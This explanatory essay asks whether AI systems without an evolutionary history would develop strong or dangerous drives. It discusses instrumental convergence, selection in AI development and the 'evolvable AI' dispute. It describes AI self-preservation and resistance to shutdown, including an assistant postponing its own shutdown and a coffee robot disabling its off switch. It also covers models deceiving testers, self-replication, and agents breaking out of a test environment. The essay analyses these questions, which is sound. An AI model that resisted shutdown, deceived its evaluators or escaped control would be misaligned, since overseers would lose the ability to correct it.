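# Would AI systems that never evolved have intense or dangerous motivations?

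## What the question asks and how these systems are made

Living things act to keep themselves alive. A thirsty animal will travel a long way to reach a water hole, and a plant in dry soil sends its roots deeper. Biologists explain such behaviour by natural selection. Organisms that failed to look after themselves left few or no descendants, and the organisms alive today inherited the mechanisms of those that succeeded. A lasting motivation that operates across many situations, such as hunger or self-preservation, is called a drive.

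Artificial intelligence (AI) systems did not evolve by natural selection. Companies and research groups build them, and people decide which ones to keep running. Computer scientists, philosophers and biologists disagree about what this implies for the systems' motivations. Some argue that even a system far more intelligent than any human would have none of the urges that lead animals to compete, hoard and fight. Others reply that strong motivation can arise in other ways, or that a system could do great harm without having drives like an animal's.

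### The reassuring argument

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun put the case for reassurance to a wide public in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. A detailed recent version comes from Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Reduced to its steps, the argument runs:

1. Strong drives come from selection for survival.
2. AI systems did not go through selection for survival.
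3. So AI systems lack strong drives.
4. So AI systems will not become dangerous of their own accord.

Heylighen uses a power cut to illustrate that AI systems lack drives. If a data centre loses electricity, the AI system running there stops and does nothing to restore the power. Its need for power plays no part in its decisions, because the data centre's staff and hardware maintain the supply. An animal that behaved this way about food would soon die. Heylighen concludes that current systems have "acquired preferences", learned from human text and feedback, which are not based on any needs of their own. He attributes the desire to dominate to creatures whose ancestors had to compete for resources.

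The argument depends on two unstated assumptions. The first is that strong drives come only from selection. If selection is just one source among several, systems that never evolved could still have strong drives, just as aeroplanes can fly even though birds gained flight through selection. The second, needed for the argument's last step, is that only a strong drive could make a system dangerous of its own accord. Some people accept most of the argument but don't take that step. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler (2026) holds that survival drives do not emerge by default from current methods of AI development. He says that what emerges is "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence to a task when someone asks, without standing goals of its own. But he expressly does not claim that capable systems are automatically safe, or that they cannot act in goal-directed ways.

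There is also a risk of winning the argument by definition. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), thinks people use the word "goal" for two different things. He says the goals of evolved creatures are non-negotiable, hold in every context, and come with a sense of self and an impulse towards self-preservation, while the goals of digital systems are narrow targets that depend on context. This may well be true of most present systems. But if a "drive" is defined as something only evolution produces, then AI systems lack drives by definition, and the question becomes whether they could have something else that is just as hard to stop.

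The conclusion is narrow because "of their own accord" excludes both harm that people deliberately do with AI systems and harm from systems that do what their makers rewarded. Heylighen himself worries about chatbots that flatter their users and reinforce their delusions.

### Four separate questions

A wild animal is motivated to stay alive. The motivation is strong, it affects much of what the animal does, and it makes the animal dangerous to whatever stands in the way. These four features can occur separately, so the reassuring argument that AI systems lack all of them has to be assessed for each one.

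- Does the system have motivation at all? Motivation is whatever in a system makes it act to bring about some outcomes rather than others.
- How intense is it? Intensity is how much cost, risk and effort the system will accept for a goal before it gives up or chooses something else.
- How wide is its scope? Scope is how much of the world, and how long a future, the goal covers.
- Is the system dangerous? This depends on the motivation, and also on what the system can do and what options it has.

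A chess program searches through possible continuations and picks moves that lead towards a win, which is enough to count as motivation in this sense. Within the game, that motivation is about as intense as it could be. The program will give up its queen and both rooks if the search finds that this leads to checkmate, and it plays its ten-thousandth game as hard as its first. But the scope of its motivation is limited to the board and a single game. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes the same point about AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo plans in pursuit of an objective, but its model of the world covers only the board. It has no representation of the computer it runs on or of the person who can switch that computer off, so it couldn't form a plan that deals with either.

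A very capable assistant with access to a company's servers might have only a slight preference for finishing jobs. Suppose it models its surroundings well enough to predict that tonight's scheduled shutdown will cut a job short, and that one command would postpone the shutdown. If the command takes almost no effort and none of the assistant's other motivations count against it, the slight preference is enough to make the assistant run it. The assistant therefore needs monitoring more than the chess program does, even though its preference is weaker.

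In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith divides the conditions for dangerous behaviour in a similar way. A system has to be able to plan, carry out its plans and understand its situation. It has to care at least a little about the consequences of its actions, over a long enough time. It also has to judge that going against its overseers is better, all things considered, than its best alternative. The time condition alone excludes many cases. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have a use for more computing power, but it has no time to break into other machines and benefit from theirs. Much of the useful work people want from AI systems is similarly short, but some is longer. Carlsmith gives the example of helping a company grow over five years.

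Confusion between these questions affects the alarming arguments as much as the reassuring one. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* accepts that economic pressure and training may favour systems that pursue goals, but doubts that pursuing goals in this sense means having "a zealous drive to control the universe". A goal can be easy to satisfy, or concern only the near future. Evidence that a system has goals is therefore weak evidence about how intense or broad those goals are.

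The danger at issue is a system that seeks to gain and keep power, and so would work against the people trying to correct it. Nuclear contamination, by contrast, is hard to remove but is not trying to stay where it is, as Carlsmith observes in the 2021 report. The possibility that an AI would resist correction is why so much of the debate concerns survival and resources, although a malfunctioning machine can do damage without pursuing either.

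### How developers make a current system

Most of the current debate concerns large language models, which are programs that produce text, and the agents that developers build around them. Each of these systems has a neural network at its core, a very large set of connected processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the output improves by some measure, so programmers do not write the system's behaviour as rules. The measure changes from one stage of development to the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, describes these stages.

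Development starts with pretraining. Developers collect an immense body of text from across the internet, and the network learns to predict it one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each position in the text, the network gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave the token that actually comes next a probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*. That is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. The training procedure then changes the network's weights slightly, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and moves on to more text. This continues for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, traces a model's knowledge of language, factual information and early reasoning ability to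 this stage.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If it is given the opening of a business letter, it will usually write the rest. It may follow a question with an answer or with a list of further questions, since documents on the internet contain both. The penalty in pretraining depends on how well the model predicted the text, not on whether the model continues to exist.

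Developers then turn the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue the training on a smaller collection of instructions paired with good responses, often in several rounds. The technical report *INTELLECT-3* (2025), for example, describes a large round on conversation and reasoning for the model of that name, followed by a smaller one on calling external tools and keeping track of long tasks.

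That project then used reinforcement learning, as most now do. In this stage, the model produces its own attempt rather than matching existing text. A scoring procedure rates the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may reflect the preferences of human judges, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of software works. Because the score depends on the result, the model can find methods that none of its human examples contained.

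In ordinary use the weights no longer change. In a chat, the model receives the conversation so far, produces a reply and stops. An agent is a model inside additional software, which developers call scaffolding. The scaffolding gives the model a goal, usually in plain language, and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model produces text that calls for one of the tools. The scaffolding runs that tool, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, repeating this loop until the task is complete or something stops it. An agent's memory can be as simple as a file of notes that it writes and later reads.

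The reassuring argument is often accompanied by the claim that AI systems are passive. Boudry writes that if nobody asks these systems anything, "they'll just sit there impassively until the end of time". That is true of a model that no one calls. However, *Against Coercion* (2026) attributes this passivity to developers having built most public systems to answer requests, and reports that they are now placing models in environments where software monitors events and keeps the model running through plans of many steps. An agent that a timer calls every minute is never idle in Boudry's sense, though the timer only gives it occasions to act and doesn't determine its goals.

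Agents also make it harder to say what has the motivation. Drexler points out that one "system" may consist of dozens of models that software starts up for brief tasks and then discards, with none of them lasting. He takes this as a reason to stop picturing AI as a creature. Carlsmith's definition of a planning system allows for such cases, since interacting parts that don't plan individually can form a system that does. So a system made of many models may still have goals, but an observer has to look for them in the behaviour of the whole.

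### Goals, and what "wants" means

A final goal is an outcome that a system pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is an outcome that it pursues because it helps with another goal. If someone's final goal is to be in New York, buying a flight and getting up early to pack are instrumental goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) used this distinction to propose two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that the same instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, are useful for very different final goals. If the instrumental convergence thesis is right, a system could act to preserve itself without having self-preservation as a final goal.

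Saying that a machine "wants" an outcome describes its behaviour. The machine acts to bring about the outcome, and adjusts its actions when circumstances change so that the outcome still happens. Because people say loosely that a thermostat is trying to warm the house, Carlsmith prefers to ask whether a system plans. A system plans if it uses a model of what its actions would cause to choose the ones that serve its objective, or does something similar enough that the same predictions hold. AlphaGo plans in this sense, but a thermostat doesn't. Writing an excellent business plan on request doesn't by itself show that a language model plans, because the model may not use that plan to choose its own actions.

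None of this implies that the system feels anything. Heylighen argues that language models have no feelings, since nothing that happens in a conversation can go well or badly for them, though other people suspect that they do. Predicting whether an agent will postpone its own shutdown doesn't require settling this question. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) similarly argues that self-preserving behaviour can appear as a side effect of ordinary goal pursuit, and that it demonstrates neither consciousness nor a survival drive like an animal's.

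### Where motivation could come from instead

A system with no evolutionary past might acquire motivations in several ways. Selection could start afresh among AI systems, because companies and customers keep some and drop others. The researcher Dan Hendrycks expects this, while in *The Selfish Machine?* Boudry and Friederich doubt it. Developers could deliberately build in lasting goals, since some customers will pay for a system that pursues an aim over years. A system with any goal could reason that it has to protect itself to achieve it. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a robot that has to avoid traffic to deliver coffee. Imitation could pass on human motives, because the text used in pretraining is full of people who fear death and seek power. Reflection, meaning a system's reasoning about itself, its situation and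 its goals, could turn scattered tendencies into a settled concern for its own future. Reinforcement learning could strengthen persistence directly, because an attempt that gets past an obstacle usually scores higher than one that stops there.

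## Natural selection and AI training compared

### How selection produces self-preservation

Natural selection works without a designer or an aim. The lizards in a population might differ in how fast they run from a moving shadow. Part of the difference is genetic, so fast lizards tend to have fast offspring. Hawks catch more of the slow lizards before they breed, so the next generation has a larger share of fast ones. After enough generations, nearly all the lizards run fast from shadows, without needing to know anything about hawks.

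A gene can spread through a population even if the advantage it gives is small. If lizards with a particular gene leave 1 per cent more offspring than lizards without it, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers is multiplied by 1.01 each generation. Leaving chance aside, a gene that one lizard in a million carries will spread to half the population in about 1,400 generations, because 1.01 multiplied by itself 1,400 times is roughly a million.

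When a hawk eats a lizard, the lizard's genes for good digestion are lost along with its genes for slow reactions, so all of an animal's traits depend on its staying alive, at least until it has bred. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler stresses that this dependence is physical. Every organism alive today comes from an unbroken chain of copied DNA that goes back billions of years, and one death before breeding anywhere in the chain would have ended it. He therefore calls self-preservation foundational in organisms, a precondition for every other trait they have.

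An animal can't learn from its own death, so selection favoured animals with internal mechanisms that reject a harmful action in advance. Heylighen calls these mechanisms "vicarious selectors", a term from Donald Campbell. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before it is poisoned. The mechanisms make mistakes, such as accepting a sweet fruit that is poisonous. But lineages that keep making the same mistake die out, and newer mechanisms make up for the faults of older ones. For example, pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and an animal that can imagine the pain keeps away from the bush. A drive such as hunger or fear consists of many mechanisms like these.

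Natural selection favors traits that help animals reproduce, and survival is only part of that. Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, and many animals risk their lives for their young. Selection for reproduction shaped animals' drives, but AI development uses different standards.

### What developers select, and by what standard

Drexler lists four things that undergo selection when people develop an AI system:

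- **Parameters**, which are the network's weights. Training keeps the changes that reduce the penalty on the training tasks.
- **Architectures**, the ways of laying out a network. Researchers keep those that learn efficiently and perform well.
- **Training procedures.** Researchers keep methods that reliably produce useful systems.
- **Data.** Developers keep the collections of examples that lead to the behaviour they want.

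At each level, the standard is how well the result does what people want, not whether a particular system continues to exist.

Adjusting weights also differs from selection in its mechanism. If *θ* stands for all the weights and *L*(*θ*) for the penalty, each step of training replaces *θ* with *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*). The gradient, ∇*L*(*θ*), gives the rate at which the penalty would rise with a slight increase in each weight, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. So a single network changes a little at a time, and each mistake helps to determine the next change, whereas a lizard that dies affects selection only through its absence. In pretraining, the developers have collected the text in advance, and the network's predictions can't lengthen the training or change the next document. A tendency to protect itself therefore couldn't lower the penalty by protecting the network,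 and could develop only as a by-product of something that does lower the penalty.

The choice among architectures, procedures and data looks more like evolution, since researchers try many variants and drop most of them. But improvements spread in ways that genes can't. Bats could never copy the wings of birds, but a laboratory can adopt a design as soon as a competitor publishes it.

Organisms also have to do things for themselves that people can do for AI systems. They have to grow, heal and reproduce, and they have to act to stay alive. Engineers can build, copy and update a model, and run it only when they need it. Drexler gives the example of systems that share what they learn across a fleet. If a company scraps one robot from such a fleet, the others keep the knowledge, so a developer can preserve knowledge without making any individual robot last.

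This comparison gives good reason to think that developers don't select AI systems for self-preservation, but it doesn't establish which traits come along with the ones they do select. For example, companies wanted answers that users would like, and Heylighen attributes chatbots' flattery to that pressure. Self-preservation could appear in the same way, without being selected for directly, if it helped systems meet developers' standards.

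### Three arguments from the missing history

In Scientific American, Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns and sharp claws, which help an animal survive and win fights but don't make it want to fight. They argue that intelligence and survival are "decoupled" in AI, so intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. As evidence, they cite other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, and female orangutans don't seek dominance, though the males of both species fight over females. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

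The animal examples support the claim that high intelligence needn't bring a desire to dominate, but not that it needn't bring a desire to survive, because elephants and orangutans work hard to stay alive. On survival, the essay's only argument is that AI systems never evolved, which doesn't rule out other sources of a survival instinct. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, made this point to LeCun in an online debate in 2019, arguing that a robot with any task has a reason to avoid being switched off. The essay also assumes that people can set a system's goals. In practice, developers choose a score and adjust the weights until the score improves, which is less exact than setting a goal.

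Drexler accepts that goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour can have sources other than evolution. He uses "contingent agency" for such behaviour when it arises from particular conditions and design choices, and contrasts it with the foundational agency of organisms. The conditions he names include reinforcement learning in which the system interacts with an environment, training on human behaviour, and designs that maintain goals over time. He notes that even in reinforcement learning, developers specify the goal from outside, and training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play. He thinks people can deal with contingent agency through better training, constraints and rules, but that a foundational drive would be much harder to counter.

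He also argues that the burden of proof is heavier for the alarming argument, which requires dangerous agency to emerge in *all* sufficiently capable AI, while his own requires only some way of building capable systems that people can steer. He expects the main harm to come from systems that succeed at pleasing people, as social media feeds do when they hold users' attention and leave them addicted or polarised.

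This is the most careful of the three versions and also the least reassuring, because something contingent can still be very common. Almost every large language model learns from human writing, and most now go through reinforcement learning, so at least two of Drexler's conditions hold for most leading systems. Whether those conditions produce lasting goals is an empirical question. The argument about burden of proof has a similar limit, because the fact that a safe design is possible doesn't mean companies will choose to build it. The distinction is still useful in practice. If a system's self-preservation comes from one part of its training, developers can change that part and see whether the behaviour weakens. A breeder couldn't do the same with hunger in cattle, because cattle without hunger wouldn't feed themselves.

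The third version makes the stronger claim that nothing can care about an outcome unless it has a fragile body to maintain. It comes from enactivism, a school of thought in biology and the philosophy of mind. Its central concept is autopoiesis, Greek for "self-production", which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced. A living cell is a network of chemical reactions that constantly rebuild the molecules and membrane they depend on. The process stops for good if food or repair fails, so things can go well or badly for the cell itself. Heylighen sees a primitive system of values in the cell's membrane, which admits nutrients and keeps out toxins.

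The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo refined the idea in a 2005 paper, *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*. Self-production is all or nothing, since a cell either keeps going or dies, so it doesn't by itself make one state of a living cell better than another. Di Paolo argued that an organism also needs adaptivity, the capacity to respond when it drifts towards the limits of what it can survive and turn back before it reaches them. A bacterium that changes direction when food becomes scarcer is a simple example.

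A language model has nothing of the kind. Heylighen calls it allopoietic, because it produces something other than itself, such as an answer or a plan, and "allotelic", because its goals serve those of its users. If he is right, this argument rules out more than the other two, because it applies to caring from any source.

Lacking a metabolism rules out only caring in a special sense, which requires that something be at stake for the system. A system can act to bring about an outcome without that. A homing missile has no metabolism and destroys itself when it succeeds, yet it corrects its course whenever the target turns, and its lack of a body makes it no less dangerous to the pilot it is chasing. Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, and the preferences he thinks language models acquire fit that definition. How firmly a system acts on those preferences depends on its training,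 so the absence of a metabolism doesn't settle it. Heylighen also argues from the limits of computation that an AI would not pursue one goal regardless of the consequences, but that argument belongs with the debate on instrumental convergence.

Self-serving behaviour can also evolve without a metabolism. Tierra is a computer simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and people don't choose which ones succeed. Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that evolution in Tierra produced selfish replicators, parasites, parasites of parasites and deception. Since these programs had no bodies, lacking a body would not prevent capable AI systems from developing self-serving behaviour if similar selection acted on them.

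### Whether selection acts on AI systems

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. The members of a population must vary, offspring must tend to resemble their parents, and some variants must leave more offspring than others. These conditions don't require genes or cells, so they can apply to anything that people or machines copy.

AI models seem to meet all three conditions. Developers release many versions, and other people modify those. A new version often starts from the weights, code or training data of an older one. The versions that succeed run on more machines and have more successors. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve by natural selection even when its members never reproduce, so the objection that models don't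 reproduce, because people copy them, isn't decisive. A better objection is that the conditions are too easy to meet, since wheat varieties and dog breeds also meet them. Knowing that a population meets them isn't enough to predict which traits will spread.

Dan Hendrycks predicts in his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies and between armed forces will favour selfish AI systems. An organisation that hands work over to AI systems gains speed and saves money, so its rivals have to do the same or fall behind. Organisations then favour the systems that get results, including those that do so by deceiving people or gaining power. These systems have more copies and more successors, even if nobody intended to build deceptive or power-seeking systems. Hendrycks uses "selfish" as biologists do, to mean that the systems' behaviour helps them spread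 at others' expense, whether or not they have selfish feelings. Boudry and Friederich quote a similar prediction from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that if people program highly capable systems badly, natural selection will favour the ones that put their own survival first.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions but deny that Hendrycks's conclusion follows. They rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework of Darwinian spaces, which treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree and places populations along several dimensions. These include how faithfully offspring resemble their parents and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck or location. They also include how abundant the variation is and whether a small change in an organism usually makes a small difference to its success. Bacteria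 evolving resistance to a drug are a clear case of Darwinian evolution. Boudry and Friederich argue that a process becomes less clearly Darwinian the more that people with foresight direct it. AI developers make changes on purpose rather than waiting for random mutations, and they test these changes and reject many before anyone outside the company uses the result.

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication. An article on the website Human Progress gives the example of dogs. If a dog attacks a person, people usually kill it or at least don't let it breed. Some breeds are aggressive towards other animals, but only because breeders wanted that. On this view, competition between companies needn't produce competitive machines, just as competition between bakeries doesn't produce aggressive bread. If customers want obedient assistants, the companies that supply them will do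 better than their competitors.

Which of the two positions is right depends largely on what buyers want and what they can notice. Competition discourages traits that buyers can see and dislike, but encourages traits that some buyers value. An army, for example, may want a drone that carries on without orders when the enemy jams its radio. If buyers can't detect a trait, their dislike of it has no effect. The domestication argument is therefore convincing for rudeness or open disobedience, but much less so for a fault that appears only in rare situations.

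Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the danger to human societies could be grave if very capable AI systems escaped human supervision and reproduced by themselves ("went feral").

### The dispute over "evolvable AI"

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that this condition may soon be met. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, uses that term for AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the standard of success and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in the ecosystem scenario reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and manipulation, even when the replicating systems are very simple. The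 danger therefore doesn't depend on AI first matching human intelligence, just as biological viruses can do harm without any intelligence.

Boudry wrote a long critique and condensed it into *Domesticated, not feral*, a commentary for the same journal. The two sides agree that breeding differs from wild selection and that wild selection of AI systems would be dangerous. They disagree about how close AI systems are to wild selection and how much safety human control provides in the meantime.

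The Darwin Gödel Machine is an experimental system that improves coding agents. It keeps an archive of agents, picks one, and uses a language model to write a modified version. It tests the new agent on programming problems and keeps it if it works and adds something interesting. Because the agents are programs that write code, an improvement in coding can improve the process that creates the next agent. Boudry says that Müller and colleagues count this among the techniques that bring AI closer to an ecosystem. He replies that people chose the programming tests, which largely determine which agents have offspring, and that none of the agents reproduces outside the experiment. He is right that this makes the process a form of breeding, but an agent that passed by exploiting a fault in the tests would also leave descendants, so people control what they breed only to the extent that the tests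 measure what they want.

#### Cleverness and control

Müller and colleagues object, in passages Boudry quotes, that farm animals are a poor comparison. Farmers breed for milk or fur colour, which have little to do with whether the farmer can manage the animal. Developers breed AI systems for cognitive ability, and people's advantage in that ability lets them keep control.

Boudry answers with the example of chess computers. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and the computers now far outplay every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This shows that ability in a task can grow without any desire to escape. But a program that models only the board couldn't form a plan to resist its owners, however strong it became. A more informative test would involve agents that can use a company's computers and understand what a shutdown would do to their work.

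#### Many breeders

People can download some models' weights and modify them without asking anyone. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. They argue that even if the original company selects for docility, platforms may later select for engagement or for evading filters, and adversaries may select for offensive capability.

Boudry points out that thousands of people also bred dogs and medieval crops without a central authority, and often without a conscious plan. He argues that their different preferences make it less likely that every line will converge on the same selfish type. He sees harm from badly intentioned breeders as caused by people, like the harm from tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes.

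That is a sensible way to assign blame, but it doesn't determine what the bred systems will do. A criminal who keeps the versions of a program that victims find hardest to delete is selecting directly for persistence, and the program is no easier to delete because a person wanted it that way. So human control of breeding prevents self-preservation only where the people in control don't want it.

#### What a breeder can see

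In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) stress that people will increasingly have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour. They call this "phenotypic" evaluation, after "phenotype", the biological term for an organism's observable features, and think it will miss rare but catastrophic failures.

If developers run 10,000 independent tests and see no failures, the system's failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If customers then use the system a million times a day in similar situations, it could fail up to about 300 times a day.

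In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that this carries some risk but calls it normal for domestication. Breeders chose dogs by their looks and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. The comparison leaves out that companies copy software. Each puppy is slightly different, and a dangerous one threatens the people near it. All copies of a model share the same weights, so a situation that makes one copy fail can make every other copy that meets it fail too.

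#### Deception without an interest

In the same essay, Boudry denies that current language models really deceive people, because he ties deception to interests. A harmless moth whose wings imitate those of a poisonous species doesn't know it is deceiving birds, but its genes benefit because moths that fool birds leave more offspring. A deployed language model, he argues, has no such interest, since its future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. His distinction between two kinds of "goal" rests on the same idea, that only the drives of evolved creatures have an interest behind them. On this view, a model produces a lie the same way it produces a declaration of love, by having learned from human text what fits the situation.

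The stake does matter to whether deceptiveness will evolve, because a trait spreads only if it leads to more copies. But Boudry's claim that AI systems have no stake is too hasty, because developers keep and extend the models that look good in their tests. A model that misled the testers into overrating it would have a better chance of becoming the basis of the next one. Boudry notes that laboratories retrain models when they find deceptive behaviour, and he takes this as evidence that domestication works. Retraining works against the deception they find, but if they find only part of it, retraining can favour the rest. Boudry accepts this reasoning for wild AI systems. He agrees with Müller and colleagues that imperfect attempts to wipe them out would favour those best at evading control, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

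A false statement misleads a person just as much if the system had no interest in making it. Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, and this leverage depends only on people believing what they read.

#### How close wild selection is

Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems have already copied themselves. Systems did so without explicit prompting in Pan and colleagues (2025), and exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies in Air and colleagues (2026). Müller and colleagues say that this ability did not evolve, but that it makes an ecosystem possible. They appeal to the precautionary principle, by which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm.

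Boudry distrusts the principle because he thinks it has often led people to ignore the harm of doing without a technology. His example is opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of fossil fuels and so caused many deaths from air pollution. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree less about policy than about theory.

He also expects some AI systems to escape eventually, and thinks society would survive. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. In a footnote he mentions one exception, early humans wiping out several species of large animals, which he attributes to a contest between a uniquely intelligent species and much less intelligent ones. He replies that wild AI systems would face well-behaved AI systems as well as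 people. The outcome would then depend on whether the well-behaved systems were at least as capable and remained reliable, and the history of parasites provides little evidence about either.

### Telling breeding from wild selection

A regulator can't make much use of either side's categories without a way to measure where a real system falls. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) makes this criticism of the original paper and proposes an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine both the model and the whole system of agents and software around it. The arguments on both sides suggest what such an assessment could look for.

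| What to look for | Breeding | Wild selection |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which systems get copied | Developers, customers or other people | Nobody: systems that make more copies of themselves become more common |
| Who provides the computers | An owner who can withdraw them | The systems obtain their own, by theft or by earning money |
| What happens when people no longer want a system | They stop it, and it stays stopped | Copies keep running somewhere |
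| How new variants get tested | People test them before wider use | By whether they go on spreading |
| Which traits spread | Traits that people want or fail to notice | Any traits that lead to more copies |

The *Human Progress* article defines domestication by human control over reproduction. By that definition, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them wander freely. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) reject this test in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*. They argue that domestic species arose from a wider range of interactions than human control, and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. This makes the domestication analogy less reassuring. If animals can become domestic without anyone directing the process, then living alongside people doesn't show that people chose an animal's traits. Likewise, if software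 spreads because it suits its users' habits, its wide use doesn't show that people chose its traits.

When AI systems help to design their successors, control over how many successors each system gets differs from control over what those successors are like. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) separates the two. In models of this general kind, the expected number of systems of type *j* in the next generation is the sum, over all current types *i*, of *n*ᵢ × *f*ᵢ × *q*ᵢⱼ, where *n*ᵢ is the number of systems of type *i*, *f*ᵢ is the number of successors each one gets, and *q*ᵢⱼ is the share of those successors that are of type *j*. The paper assumes that people control *f*, because they decide which systems receive computing power. But the programs determine *q*, because they write their successors. People would then be choosing among designs that AI systems had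 produced, with less knowledge of how each one worked, and anyone who checked only who approves the copying would miss this change.

People still hold most of the control in the table's middle column. Companies own the computers that run the leading models and decide which versions to keep. Control is weaker for models with downloadable weights, because the original developer can't recall them, although each user still decides whether to run a copy. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay cites the 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and calls the agents' methods a functional form of self-preservation and replication. The incident shows that agents can act outside their developers' control. For wild selection, they would also have to leave copies that differed from one another, passed on those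 differences, and kept running when people tried to stop them. The clearest evidence of wild selection would be a line of AI systems that its owners had tried to delete, in which later copies were harder to remove than earlier ones although nobody had designed them to be.

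## Drives that follow from having a goal

A system that can plan may protect itself even if it never evolved, because it can work out that its plan will fail if someone switches it off.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that highly intelligent systems would tend to seek power for this sort of reason. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is the best-known statement of the idea, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the five kinds of instrumental goal he named. Suppose an AI system's only final goal is to make a digital copy of every manuscript in a large archive. It would then have a use for all five:

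- **Self-preservation.** If someone shuts the system down, the remaining manuscripts stay uncopied.
- **Goal-content integrity**, which means keeping its present goals. If someone retrains the system to copy maps, the manuscripts also stay uncopied.
- **Cognitive enhancement.** A system that reads faded ink better makes fewer mistakes.
- **Technological perfection.** Better scanners finish the job sooner.
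- **Resource acquisition.** More money buys more scanners.

Later writers add a sixth drive, keeping options open. The thesis has exceptions. For example, a system whose final goal was its own shutdown would have no reason to try to survive.

Motivation of this kind differs from an animal's. The archive system has a reason to avoid shutdown only while it still has manuscripts to copy, whereas a mouse runs from an owl even if it has nothing left to do.

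### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell condensed the argument into the remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A small calculation shows what it depends on.

A robot's only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee, and the delivery is worth *R* to it. Someone will switch it off on the way with probability *p*. The robot can disable its off switch first, using time and effort worth *c*. If it leaves the switch alone, the expected value is (1 − *p*)*R*. If it disables the switch, the value is *R* − *c*. Disabling is better when *R* − *c* > (1 − *p*)*R*, which simplifies to *c* < *pR*.

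With *R* = 1 and *p* = 0.1, the robot disables the switch whenever *c* is less than 0.1. A designer could discourage this by adding a penalty *d* for tampering with the switch. The robot then disables it only when *c* + *d* < *pR*. The table uses *c* = 0.02.

| Value of the coffee, *R* | Penalty, *d* | Expected value if it leaves the switch | Value if it disables the switch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
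| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.98 | Disables |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.78 | Leaves it |
| 10 | 0.2 | 9.00 | 9.78 | Disables |

The penalty works for an ordinary cup of coffee but fails for one worth ten times as much. In this example, it stops working once *R* exceeds 2.2.

*R* is everything the robot would lose if someone switched it off. If its goal is to serve a single cup, *R* is 1. If it expects to serve 250 cups a year and the shutdown would be permanent, *R* is 250 for one year of service, and *pR* is 25. So a goal that extends far into the future can give a system a strong reason to resist shutdown even if each part of the goal matters little.

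### The 2019 debate

Russell used a harsher version of this example in his online debate with LeCun and Zador, which followed their Scientific American essay. In it, a person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said that the best solution includes pressing the button, however small the chance of interference, even though nobody gave the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct. He called this a simple mathematical observation. It is correct for the case he described, where pressing the button has no downside for the robot, because any *p* above zero is enough when *c* is zero.

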